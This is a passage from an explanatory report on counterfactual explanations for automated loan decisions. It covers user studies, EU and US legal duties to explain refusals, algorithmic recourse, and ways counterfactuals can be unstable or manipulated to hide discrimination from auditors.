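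In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and feature contributions. Participants predicted either reoffending, which people felt they knew something about, or the type of forest on a piece of land, which they felt they knew little about. Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and trust it only as much as it deserved. On the forest task, many explanations did none of these things. On the reoffending task, feature contributions passed more of the tests, while counterfactuals did not seem to bring people's trust closer to what the model deserved.

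### Counterfactuals and "because"

Psychologists have more often compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which use "because" instead of "if". Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 people to predict the decisions of an app called SafeLimit. From five features, such as body weight and units of alcohol, it worked out whether somebody was over the legal limit for driving. After each of the first 40 predictions, participants saw the right answer with one of three statements:

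- **Counterfactual:** John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4.
- **Causal:** "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units."
- **No explanation:** "John is over the limit."

They then predicted 40 more cases without any help.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
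| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations, by 4.6 percentage points, or about two more correct answers in every 40. The paper gives the standardised effect size as 0.22, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.57. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), states that counterfactuals slightly improve on causal explanations, but in this experiment the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

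However, participants rated counterfactuals much higher than causal explanations for satisfaction, by 0.76 standard deviations, and for trust in the app, by 0.88. They did not rate counterfactuals significantly higher than a bare statement of the result. Much of the gap therefore comes from the low ratings of the causal explanations, perhaps because "he drank 4 units" only repeated a figure already on the screen.

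The kind of feature made more difference than the kind of explanation. With practice, participants got better at cases about gender and whether the person had eaten, which have two possible values each, but not at cases about weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023) added an experiment with 211 people, who were more accurate when the researchers had turned the continuous features into categories. All three of the invented bank's features are continuous, so its counterfactuals are the harder kind. Applicants might learn more from "if your income had been in the middle band", although this would not give them an exact target.

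Celar and Byrne asked whether the result depends on how much people know about the subject. They used SafeLimit again, along with ChemSafe, an invented app that decided whether a chemical was safe to handle. ChemSafe followed the same logic but used unfamiliar terms, such as "PNEC rating". Participants rated explanations for 16 cases and then saw 16 new cases without explanations. The explanations gave the direction of a change but no figure, as in "if she had drunk fewer units of alcohol".

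In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the apps' decisions. They rated counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, and the type of explanation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings once the effect of familiarity was set aside. They predicted equally well with both types, but were more accurate for SafeLimit, the more familiar app. They correctly predicted 66% of its decisions and 56% of ChemSafe's, where guessing would give 50%.

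The second experiment asked 173 other people to make a decision of their own, such as whether they would drive with the figures on the screen. Their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactuals, though the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The advantage held only for cases under the limit, and causal explanations worked better for cases over it. Celar and Byrne suggest that people take most notice of whichever explanation mentions the bad outcome. That is the counterfactual for someone under the limit ("You would have been over the limit if ...") and the causal explanation for someone over it ("You are over the limit because ...").

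If the same pattern held for loans, a refused applicant would learn more from a causal explanation ("because") than from a counterfactual one ("if"), since the refusal is the bad outcome. That is a large extrapolation from an experiment about drinking and driving, and loan applicants want to obtain something rather than avoid a danger. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the average advantage of counterfactuals as evidence that they are a good way to explain refusals.

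There is less evidence on rules, because the causal sentences in these experiments described single cases rather than general conditions. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some participants received rules that contrasted the advice with an alternative, and others received examples of past situations. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, the rules made people feel they understood the system better and helped them identify the decisive feature, but neither rules nor examples helped participants predict the app's advice or choose the right dose.

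Lage and colleagues gave people complete sets of rules. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people used the rules to predict a system's recommendation quickly and accurately, but were slower and less accurate when asked whether a particular change would alter it. Rules apply directly to new cases, while a counterfactual gives a change that would alter the recommendation, so which is easier to understand depends partly on the task people are given.

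### What people prefer and what they consider fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how explanations affect people's sense of justice. They wrote stories about people who had suffered from an automated decision, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account, and compared four styles of explanation:

- Input influence gives each feature a positive or negative weight.
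- Sensitivity gives the change in each feature that would have altered the decision, much like a set of counterfactuals.
- Case-based explanation describes the most similar person in the training data.
- Demographic explanation gives statistics about people of the same age, gender or occupation.

In one experiment, 325 people each saw 12 stories, all with the same style of explanation or with none. The style had little effect, though it made a significant difference to whether people thought the system used appropriate factors and, in the loan stories only, whether they thought the process was fair. In another experiment, 65 people saw one person receive bad decisions from four companies, each with a different style of explanation. The style mattered more in this experiment, and people consistently rated case-based explanations as less fair than sensitivity explanations.

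An applicant who deals with one bank is in the same position as the first group, and would probably react more to the refusal than to the form of the explanation. Someone who applies to several lenders might notice that the explanations differ in style. All the cases were fictional and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiments show how people react to the styles, not whether the styles describe a model correctly.

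In interviews, 19 people gave some reasons for their reactions. One approved of a lender that mentioned an extra £2,000 of income, saying the lender should "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another found such exact figures arbitrary and said, "I don't know why the cut-off is like that." An exact figure such as £43,000 is useful as a target, but it can also make the bank's threshold look unjustified.

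Preferences also vary with the situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (*From Facts to Foils*, 2025) showed 17 people six scenes in which an automated home or office did something unexpected. In one, the air conditioning was on "because it is sunny and all windows are closed". For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but also ranked them last more often.

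Participants tended to choose causal explanations when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system was doing and the counterfactual gave them a practical way to do it. They rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94), but rated the content of the two types almost equally. A better template might narrow the gap in language ratings, because some of the counterfactuals were awkwardly worded, such as one that explained what the blinds would have done "if the plant lights were not off". The study had only 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts, and its scenes differed in several ways at once, so its explanations for people's preferences are only suggestive.

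### Which counterfactuals work best

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer tested whether plausible counterfactuals help people more than close ones. In their online game, players chose plants to feed a group of aliens and tried to work out which diet made the group grow. Between rounds, the players saw a counterfactual diet that would have worked better. One set of players saw the closest such diet to the one they had chosen, while for the other set the diet also had to resemble those in the program's training data.

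Players with the closest counterfactuals learned more, although both groups rated their experience about the same. They may have learned more because a diet close to their own choice made it easier to see which change mattered. The result does not show that lenders can ignore plausibility, because most people would notice that a 20-year-old cannot have 15 years of credit history, but players had no such knowledge of what aliens normally eat.

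Kuhl discussed a later experiment with the same game in AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023). It compared counterfactuals that described a better result with ones that described a worse result. Players produced the most aliens when given descriptions of better results. This seems to conflict with Celar and Byrne's finding about bad outcomes, but the players wanted to increase a number, while the drivers needed to recognise a danger. A loan applicant, like the players, wants a better result, so Kuhl's result gives some support to telling applicants what would have led to approval.

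Other experiments cast doubt on the usual measures of a good counterfactual. Most methods try to change as few features as possible, but Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people seemed to prefer explanations that changed three or four. Closeness may not match how much effort people think a change would take either. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications. Its results support measuring the difficulty of a change separately for each person, since an extra £5,000 of income may be easy for one applicant to earn and impossible for another. These studies measured preferences, so they do not show that people understand longer or more personal counterfactuals better.

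### Better decisions and wrong advice

A loan officer needs to know when to overrule a model. Explanations that make people agree with the model more often will improve decisions if the model is usually right, but they cause over-reliance if people also follow its mistakes. Röber and colleagues' participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so the interval group gained by choosing the model. However, the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so they cannot tell whether the group would have trusted a worse model just as much.

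In the insulin experiment, people tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong, and neither rules nor examples prevented this. The problem is especially serious for the rules, because they also made people more confident that they understood the system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right.

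In two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, Celar and Byrne tested wrong decisions differently, by reversing every decision and explanation the apps gave. For example, an explanation might now be that somebody would have been over the limit if they had drunk *less*. People noticed the problem with SafeLimit and rated its explanations much less helpful than ChemSafe's. When they later predicted SafeLimit's decisions or made their own, they agreed with its reversed logic only 42% to 43% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. With ChemSafe they agreed 52% to 53% of the time.

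Counterfactuals were no better than causal explanations at exposing the mistakes. People's own knowledge of alcohol protected them, but they had no such knowledge of chemicals. The experiments show that a false explanation can seem reasonable to people who have nothing to check it against. They do not measure over-reliance directly, because participants could not see the app's advice when they made their decisions.

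Some experiments have found that explanations improve decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judged the fat content of meals with help from an AI system's recommendations. Those who also saw explanations answered 74% correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, in which all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In tasks like these, people can compare an explanation with the meal or text in front of them.

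Fok and Weld's central argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is that explanations rarely help people and AI systems do better together than either would alone, because few explanations let people verify the system's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a compatible result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In their maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

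A counterfactual does little to help a loan officer in this way. The officer can confirm that the model would approve the applicant at £43,000, but this is no evidence that refusing at £30,000 was right. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them how confident the AI system was. The loan officer might therefore do as well just seeing the model's confidence, for example that the applicant scored 32 when 45 was needed.

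Loan officers might still learn from explanations over months of work, but most experiments last less than an hour. Research on learning from feedback is also limited. The meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) included ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task, and only four of those tested AI explanations.

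The most encouraging result for applicants comes from a study by Dodge and colleagues, in which people judged whether a system had treated particular individuals fairly. Warren and colleagues report that sensitivity explanations helped these people notice problems in individual cases better than feature influences, similar cases or demographic statistics did. But the participants were judging other people's cases, and there was unfairness for them to find. None of these experiments tested whether an applicant whose £3,000 debt is recorded as £13,000 would discover the mistake from a counterfactual about income.

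## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for legal as well as psychological reasons. In 2017 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that it does. Two newer EU laws contain similar rights, and since the 1970s American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. None of these laws prescribes a technical method, so a lender has to work out whether feature weights, rules or counterfactuals are enough.

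### The dispute over the GDPR

The dispute concerned four parts of the GDPR:

- **Article 22** restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.
- **Articles 13 and 14** require organisations to tell people about such decision-making when they collect the data or soon afterwards. They must include "meaningful information about the logic involved".
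- **Article 15** lets people request this information at any time.
- **Recital 71** mentions a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding in themselves.

Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, since only Recital 71 mentioned one. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision exists, so an organisation can only describe its system in general terms. Article 15 uses almost the same words, and Wachter and colleagues gave it the same meaning, as did an advisory group of data protection regulators in its 2017 guidelines. Their argument was weak here because people can use Article 15 after a decision, when there are specific reasons to disclose. Wachter and colleagues cited one legal commentator, von Lewinski, who read Article 15 as almost a right to the main reasons, but they rejected that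 reading.

Wachter and colleagues also saw practical obstacles to any legal right to an explanation. The right would cover only fully automated decisions with serious effects, complex models are hard to explain, and companies want to protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming their systems. They therefore suggested that organisations go beyond the law and offer counterfactuals to anyone who asks. They called these explanations "unconditional" because people would receive them regardless of whether the decision was favourable or whether a human took part in it.

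They compared the GDPR with three aims that a person might have:

- **Understanding the decision.** On their reading, the GDPR entitled people only to a general overview, while a counterfactual also tells them something about their own case.
- **Contesting it.** Article 22 allows people to contest a decision and Article 16 lets them correct inaccurate data, but neither obliges the organisation to reveal which data mattered. Someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual about income at least tells them to check the income figure.
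- **Altering a future decision.** The GDPR does not address this aim, although the regulators' guidelines suggested that insurers could give drivers tips on lowering their premiums.

Counterfactuals protect trade secrets less well than this proposal implies, at least for simple models. Suppose the invented bank tells the refused applicant three ways to get the loan: an income of £43,000, a credit history of eight and a third years, or an income of £33,000 with no debt. The applicant can then work out the bank's whole formula, in which a year of credit history is worth £3,000 of income and £1,000 of debt cancels out £2,000 of income. A complex model would take far more counterfactuals to reconstruct, but Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several and perhaps letting outside auditors request them automatically.

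### CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic involved in the rating. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further information.

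In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the company. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but she could not tell from this how it had reached her score. The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good. Yet the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough.

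CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert named, among other things, the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

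On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues had found no explicit link between the right to information and the right to contest, but the Court inferred one from the purpose of the law.

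The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complex. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court therefore did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum.

The judgment also says that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That is in effect a counterfactual explanation, so the remark supports using counterfactuals, but it does not guarantee that every counterfactual is enough. The Court left the decision to the Vienna court, and other parts of the judgment require more than a single changed figure. For example, CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used.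 *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's non-binding press release about the ruling, adds that she must be able to understand *how* the company used them.

If the example bank gave the refused applicant only a single counterfactual about income, the applicant would not learn that the bank also used debt and credit history. It would be much safer for the bank to list the data it used and then give several counterfactuals.

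The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

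### When a credit score counts as a decision

Dun & Bradstreet supplied only the score, while the phone operator refused the contract. This arrangement could leave a customer without an explanation, because the scoring company could say it had made no decision and the operator could say it did not know how the score worked. The Court had addressed this problem on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in whether the lender grants credit (recounted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

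If the invented bank bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone below 45, the score would clearly play that role. This is less clear if a loan officer considers the score alongside other evidence and sometimes overrules it. The Court had paused CK's case until it decided the SCHUFA case.

This division of work also affects which explanation is practical. The agency can produce an attribution of the score on its own, such as how much income contributed to a score of 32. But it cannot produce a counterfactual about the loan, such as what income would have led to approval, unless the bank reveals its threshold.

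### The Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, creates a separate right for borrowers in Article 18. According to SmarterArticles, a consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask for:

- human intervention
- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
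- a chance to express a view
- a review of the assessment and the decision

The legal scholar Łukasz Górski points out that under the directive, automated processing only has to be "involved", whereas the GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an employee approve each refusal.

The rules apply from 20 November 2026, but a directive generally needs national legislation before a consumer can rely on it against a private lender. Austria's new act came into force on that date and also covers small loans, interest-free credit and "buy now, pay later" offers (KSV1870, *Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026*, 2026). Germany's new credit law applies from the same day (Verbraucherzentrale NRW, *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*). Spain was late, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported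 at the beginning of October that Brussels had given the country two months to adapt its rules. A refused applicant may therefore have a stronger claim in Austria than in Spain.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk AI systems, including those used to assess creditworthiness and select job applicants. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of such a system. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

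Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, so it reaches further than the GDPR. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A refused borrower can often rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, so Article 86 may matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejected partly because of an AI score.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed many rules on high-risk systems. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article has formally applied since August.

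However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed provisions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses in Annex III, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. The applicant's reading gives the August date some effect, but the bank's is also plausible, and the text of the amendments does not settle which is correct.

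The exemption for older systems may have a longer effect. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in use or on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Taken literally, this also exempts unchanged systems from Article 86. A bank that installs a credit model in 2026 and never substantially changes it might never have to explain a decision under the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that companies can keep selling units of the same model without new obligations. Older systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

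### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress extended in 1976, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal, either automatically or on request. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards is not enough.

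The official commentary on Regulation B has long described two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to give for denying credit. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Both methods are forms of feature attribution, but they use different baselines and so can produce different reasons.

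Suppose applicants who only just got a loan from the invented bank averaged £35,000 in income, £4,000 in debts and six years of credit history, which gives a score of 45.

| Points lost by the refused applicant | Income | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with all applicants | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Compared with applicants who just passed | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Income is the main reason by one method and credit history by the other, and lenders may use either. The comparison with applicants who just passed is more relevant to the refusal, because its points add up to the 13 the applicant lacked.

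An American refusal letter can also be very brief. According to the commentary, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A letter that lists only "income" and "length of credit history" could therefore be complete, even though it gives the applicant no figure to aim for. But the lender must not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see its relevance.

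In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons when they deny credit. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

### Which explanations would be enough?

The Court of Justice has ruled on the content of an explanation under the GDPR, but not under the two newer EU laws in the table below. The assessments of those two laws are therefore interpretations of their wording.

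| Law | Feature weights | Rules | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Possibly, if the lender explains them plainly and connects the score with the decision | Possibly, if they are short and describe the real model | Possibly, as the Court suggested, but one alone may omit data that the model used |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Useful for the effect on the decision, but probably not enough alone | Closest to an account of the logic, but may omit the risks | Probably not enough alone, because they reveal little about the logic or risks |
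| AI Act, Article 86 | Could describe the main elements, but not the system's role in the procedure | Same limits as weights | One alone may omit main elements, and does not describe the system's role |
| US Regulation B | Yes, once the lender turns the largest ones into specific reasons | Only if their conditions include all the principal reasons | Only if they mention all the principal reasons |

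Explanations that come from a simplified copy of the model, such as a small decision tree or one of LIME's local formulas, may not satisfy the words "actually applied" in the judgment, because the copy may describe a procedure the bank did not apply to this applicant. Counterfactuals checked on the original model and rules proved by a solver avoid this problem.

Formulas may also be more acceptable than the judgment first suggests. The Court rejected the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", but the invented bank's formula is short enough to put into words:

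> We used your income, your debts and the length of your credit history. Income and a longer history raise your score, and debts lower it. You scored 32 and needed 45. You would have got the loan with either an income of £43,000 or nine years of credit history.

This explanation combines a general description of the model with two counterfactuals, and it seems likely to satisfy the GDPR. The consumer directive would probably also require it to address the risks of the processing. An American lender could include less, but would still have to make clear which factors were the principal reasons for the decision.

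### Legal criticism in 2026

Several researchers doubt that technical explanations can do what European law expects of them. Górski calls them a "regulatory fiction", according to SmarterArticles. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found in a systematic review that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. SmarterArticles also warns of the "hollow explanation", which is correct and legally defensible but almost useless to the person who receives it.

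The criticism applies better to common practice than to the GDPR as the Court now interprets it. The Court decided that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people contest the decision, so a lender whose explanation is useless for that has a weak legal defence. Enforcement is the harder problem, because few people would persist as long as CK did. She won in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the company had to tell her about a €10 contract.

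*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can at most show that a model makes errors somewhere near a person's case, which is not enough reason to overturn the decision in that case. If this is right, an explanation could meet the Court's standard of clarity without giving the person grounds for a successful challenge.

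But people can use other rights along with the right to an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues consider incorrect data much stronger evidence against a decision, and argue that existing EU law already gives people some access to such evidence. The judgment in CK's case supports the latter point, because the Court held that a separate part of Article 15 entitles people to see their personal data and check that they are correct. The applicant whose debts the bank recorded wrongly should therefore ask for a copy of the data as well as an explanation.

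## Using a counterfactual to change or challenge a decision

An applicant who learns that an income of £43,000 would have led to approval can seek recourse, which means changing something to get a better decision next time, or contest the refusal as a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that people who seek recourse accept that the bank judged them correctly and want to become borrowers who get the loan and repay it, whereas people who contest a refusal believe they would have repaid the loan.

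### Why a counterfactual is not yet advice

A counterfactual shows which features would have to be different for the decision to change, but not how a person could change them. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) argues that anyone who treats a counterfactual as advice assumes that a person can change the listed features while everything else stays the same, and that a change the program counts as small will also be easy.

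In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The closest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But applicants save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. Counted five times, that $3,000 adds $15,000, which together with the raise makes up the whole $25,000.

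Side effects can also work against the applicant. Suppose the refused applicant at the invented bank finds a job that pays £43,000 but has to borrow £4,000 for a car to get there. The score is then only 37, and the job would have to pay £51,000 for the application to succeed.

Some features, such as race, cannot change, and others, such as a credit score, change only as a result of other things. Credit history grows only with time, so the counterfactual "nine years of credit history" means waiting five years. Some applicants have no route to approval. The refused applicant is one of them if only the debt can change. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) studies such fixed predictions. A lender should tell these applicants that they have no route, instead of offering a counterfactual they cannot reach.

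### Searching over actions

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest set of actions instead of the closest changed case. Their method needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how the features influence one another. Suppose again that the applicant pays off £1,000 of debt for every extra £5,000 of income. In thousands of pounds, the equation is

debt = u − income/5

where u stands for everything else that affects this person's debt, such as past purchases. The program then takes three steps, which come from Judea Pearl's work on causation:

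1. It works out u from the real case. With an income of 30 and a debt of 5, u is 5 + 6 = 11.
2. It applies the action, here by setting income to a new value while u stays at 11.
3. It recalculates whatever depends on income. Debt becomes 11 − income/5, so the score becomes 1.4 × income − 10.

The score reaches 45 at an income of about £39,300, which is £3,700 less than the ordinary counterfactual requires.

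The program also needs to be told whether an action adds to the existing causes or replaces them. Suppose a relative pays off £2,000 of the debt. If the applicant still uses part of any pay rise to reduce the rest, an income of about £36,400 is enough. If the applicant stops making those repayments, the debt stays at £3,000 and the income has to reach £39,000.

Karimi and colleagues tried the method on a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as a risky customer, the ordinary counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Under the causal method, he could instead wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. By their measure, this would take 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, acting on ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the causal actions for one type of model and 65% more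 for another.

These figures do not show that the advice would work. If the causal model is right, the causal search cannot do worse than ordinary counterfactuals, because its options include the same actions. The researchers also estimated their equations by fitting straight lines to the data, which does not show what would happen if somebody deliberately changed a feature. They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely available, but reply that ordinary counterfactuals also rely on a causal model, one in which no feature affects any other. They are right, but a lender would still need the correct equations. It would be simpler to ask applicants how they would raise their income, and then run the decision model on the whole situation they expect to be in.

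### Four hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make a broader criticism, which also covers the reasons in American refusal letters. They argue that such explanations are useful only if four assumptions hold:

1. **A change in a feature corresponds to an action.** A borrower can raise their income by changing jobs or by waiting for a pay rise. If the lender also counts time in the current job, changing jobs may lead to another refusal, while waiting improves both features.
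2. **The training data show which changes are comparable.** One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. The year is equally long for the borrower in both cases.
3. **Only this decision matters.** Somebody who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one because a lender values long employment.
4. **The model is stable and monotonic, and has only two outcomes.** A model is monotonic if moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the result worse.

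If a model is not monotonic, people who do more than a counterfactual recommends can get a worse result than if they had just met it. For example, the model might favour applicants with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Lenders also rarely choose between just two outcomes, because they set interest rates too. A borrower who wants a cheap loan may receive a counterfactual that leads only to an expensive one, and may never learn that the cheap loan required something else.

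A lender could try to choose a suitable counterfactual for each person, but it would need to know about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. The lender also gains a new power, since it can choose the counterfactual that leads to its most profitable loan. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) examines how to personalise recourse. Asking people about their limits is less intrusive than collecting data about them, although Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can list every limit that matters.

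A borrower who is told only about income may not know that taking on more debt would undo the benefit of a higher income. The bank can easily prevent this by adding "with the same debt and credit history" to the explanation and by naming every feature the model uses.

### When the bank changes its model

Lenders regularly retrain their models, and explanations can make retraining necessary. For instance, if many applicants respond to explanations by working overtime just before they apply, income may become a worse predictor of repayment.

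Suppose the bank's next model subtracts three times the debt instead of twice. The applicant returns a few months later with an income of £43,000, the same debt and still four full years of credit history. The new score is 43 − 15 + 12 = 40, and the bank refuses again, although the applicant did what the explanation described.

Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model changes. This protects the applicant but could oblige the bank to lend to somebody it now considers a bad risk. The bank could limit this problem by setting an end date, for example by promising to honour the £43,000 target for 12 months if the applicant's other figures get no worse.

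The alternative is a target with a safety margin. An income of £48,000 scores 50 under the old formula and 45 under the new one, so it is enough under both, but the applicant has to earn another £5,000. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating recourse methods, cites several papers on making counterfactuals robust to changes in the model, including one on this trade-off between robustness and the effort required of the applicant. Unlike a promise, which covers any change to the model, a margin protects only against changes of roughly the size the designers expected.

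### Unstable and manipulated counterfactuals

A counterfactual can also change while the model stays the same. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that improve a changed case step by step, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues. A tiny difference in the starting point may lead these methods to a different local minimum, so two almost identical applicants can receive very different targets.

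A dishonest lender could manipulate counterfactuals to hide discrimination. Auditors sometimes test a model for discrimination by comparing the average distance from refused men and refused women to their counterfactuals. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks for which these averages looked similar, even though the favoured group could gain approval through smaller changes that the standard search missed. The search found these smaller changes if the lender first altered the favoured applicants' data slightly, for example by changing a man's age by half a year.

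In the most extreme case, the hidden counterfactuals were about a twentieth as far away as usual. The researchers built these networks to deceive, so the figure does not describe ordinary models. But it shows that an auditor who runs only one standard search can miss serious unfairness.

Slack and colleagues found that adding random noise before the search, letting it change fewer features and using a smaller model were each partial defences. In one test, noise reduced the hidden advantage from about twentyfold to 1.2-fold, but the network's accuracy was also lower (75% instead of 81%). Where an exact solver is fast enough, it would remove this particular weakness because it does not get stuck in local minima. The invented bank's linear model is safe for the same reason, since every search with a given distance measure leads to equally close answers.

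### Equal recourse for different groups

Even a model built without any intent to deceive can make recourse harder for one group than another. Suppose a newcomer to the country has the same £30,000 income and £5,000 debts as the refused applicant, but no credit history. The bank refuses both, but the first applicant would need an income of £43,000 to be approved and the newcomer would need £55,000. The formula does not include nationality, and comparing the decisions would not reveal the disparity because both are refusals.

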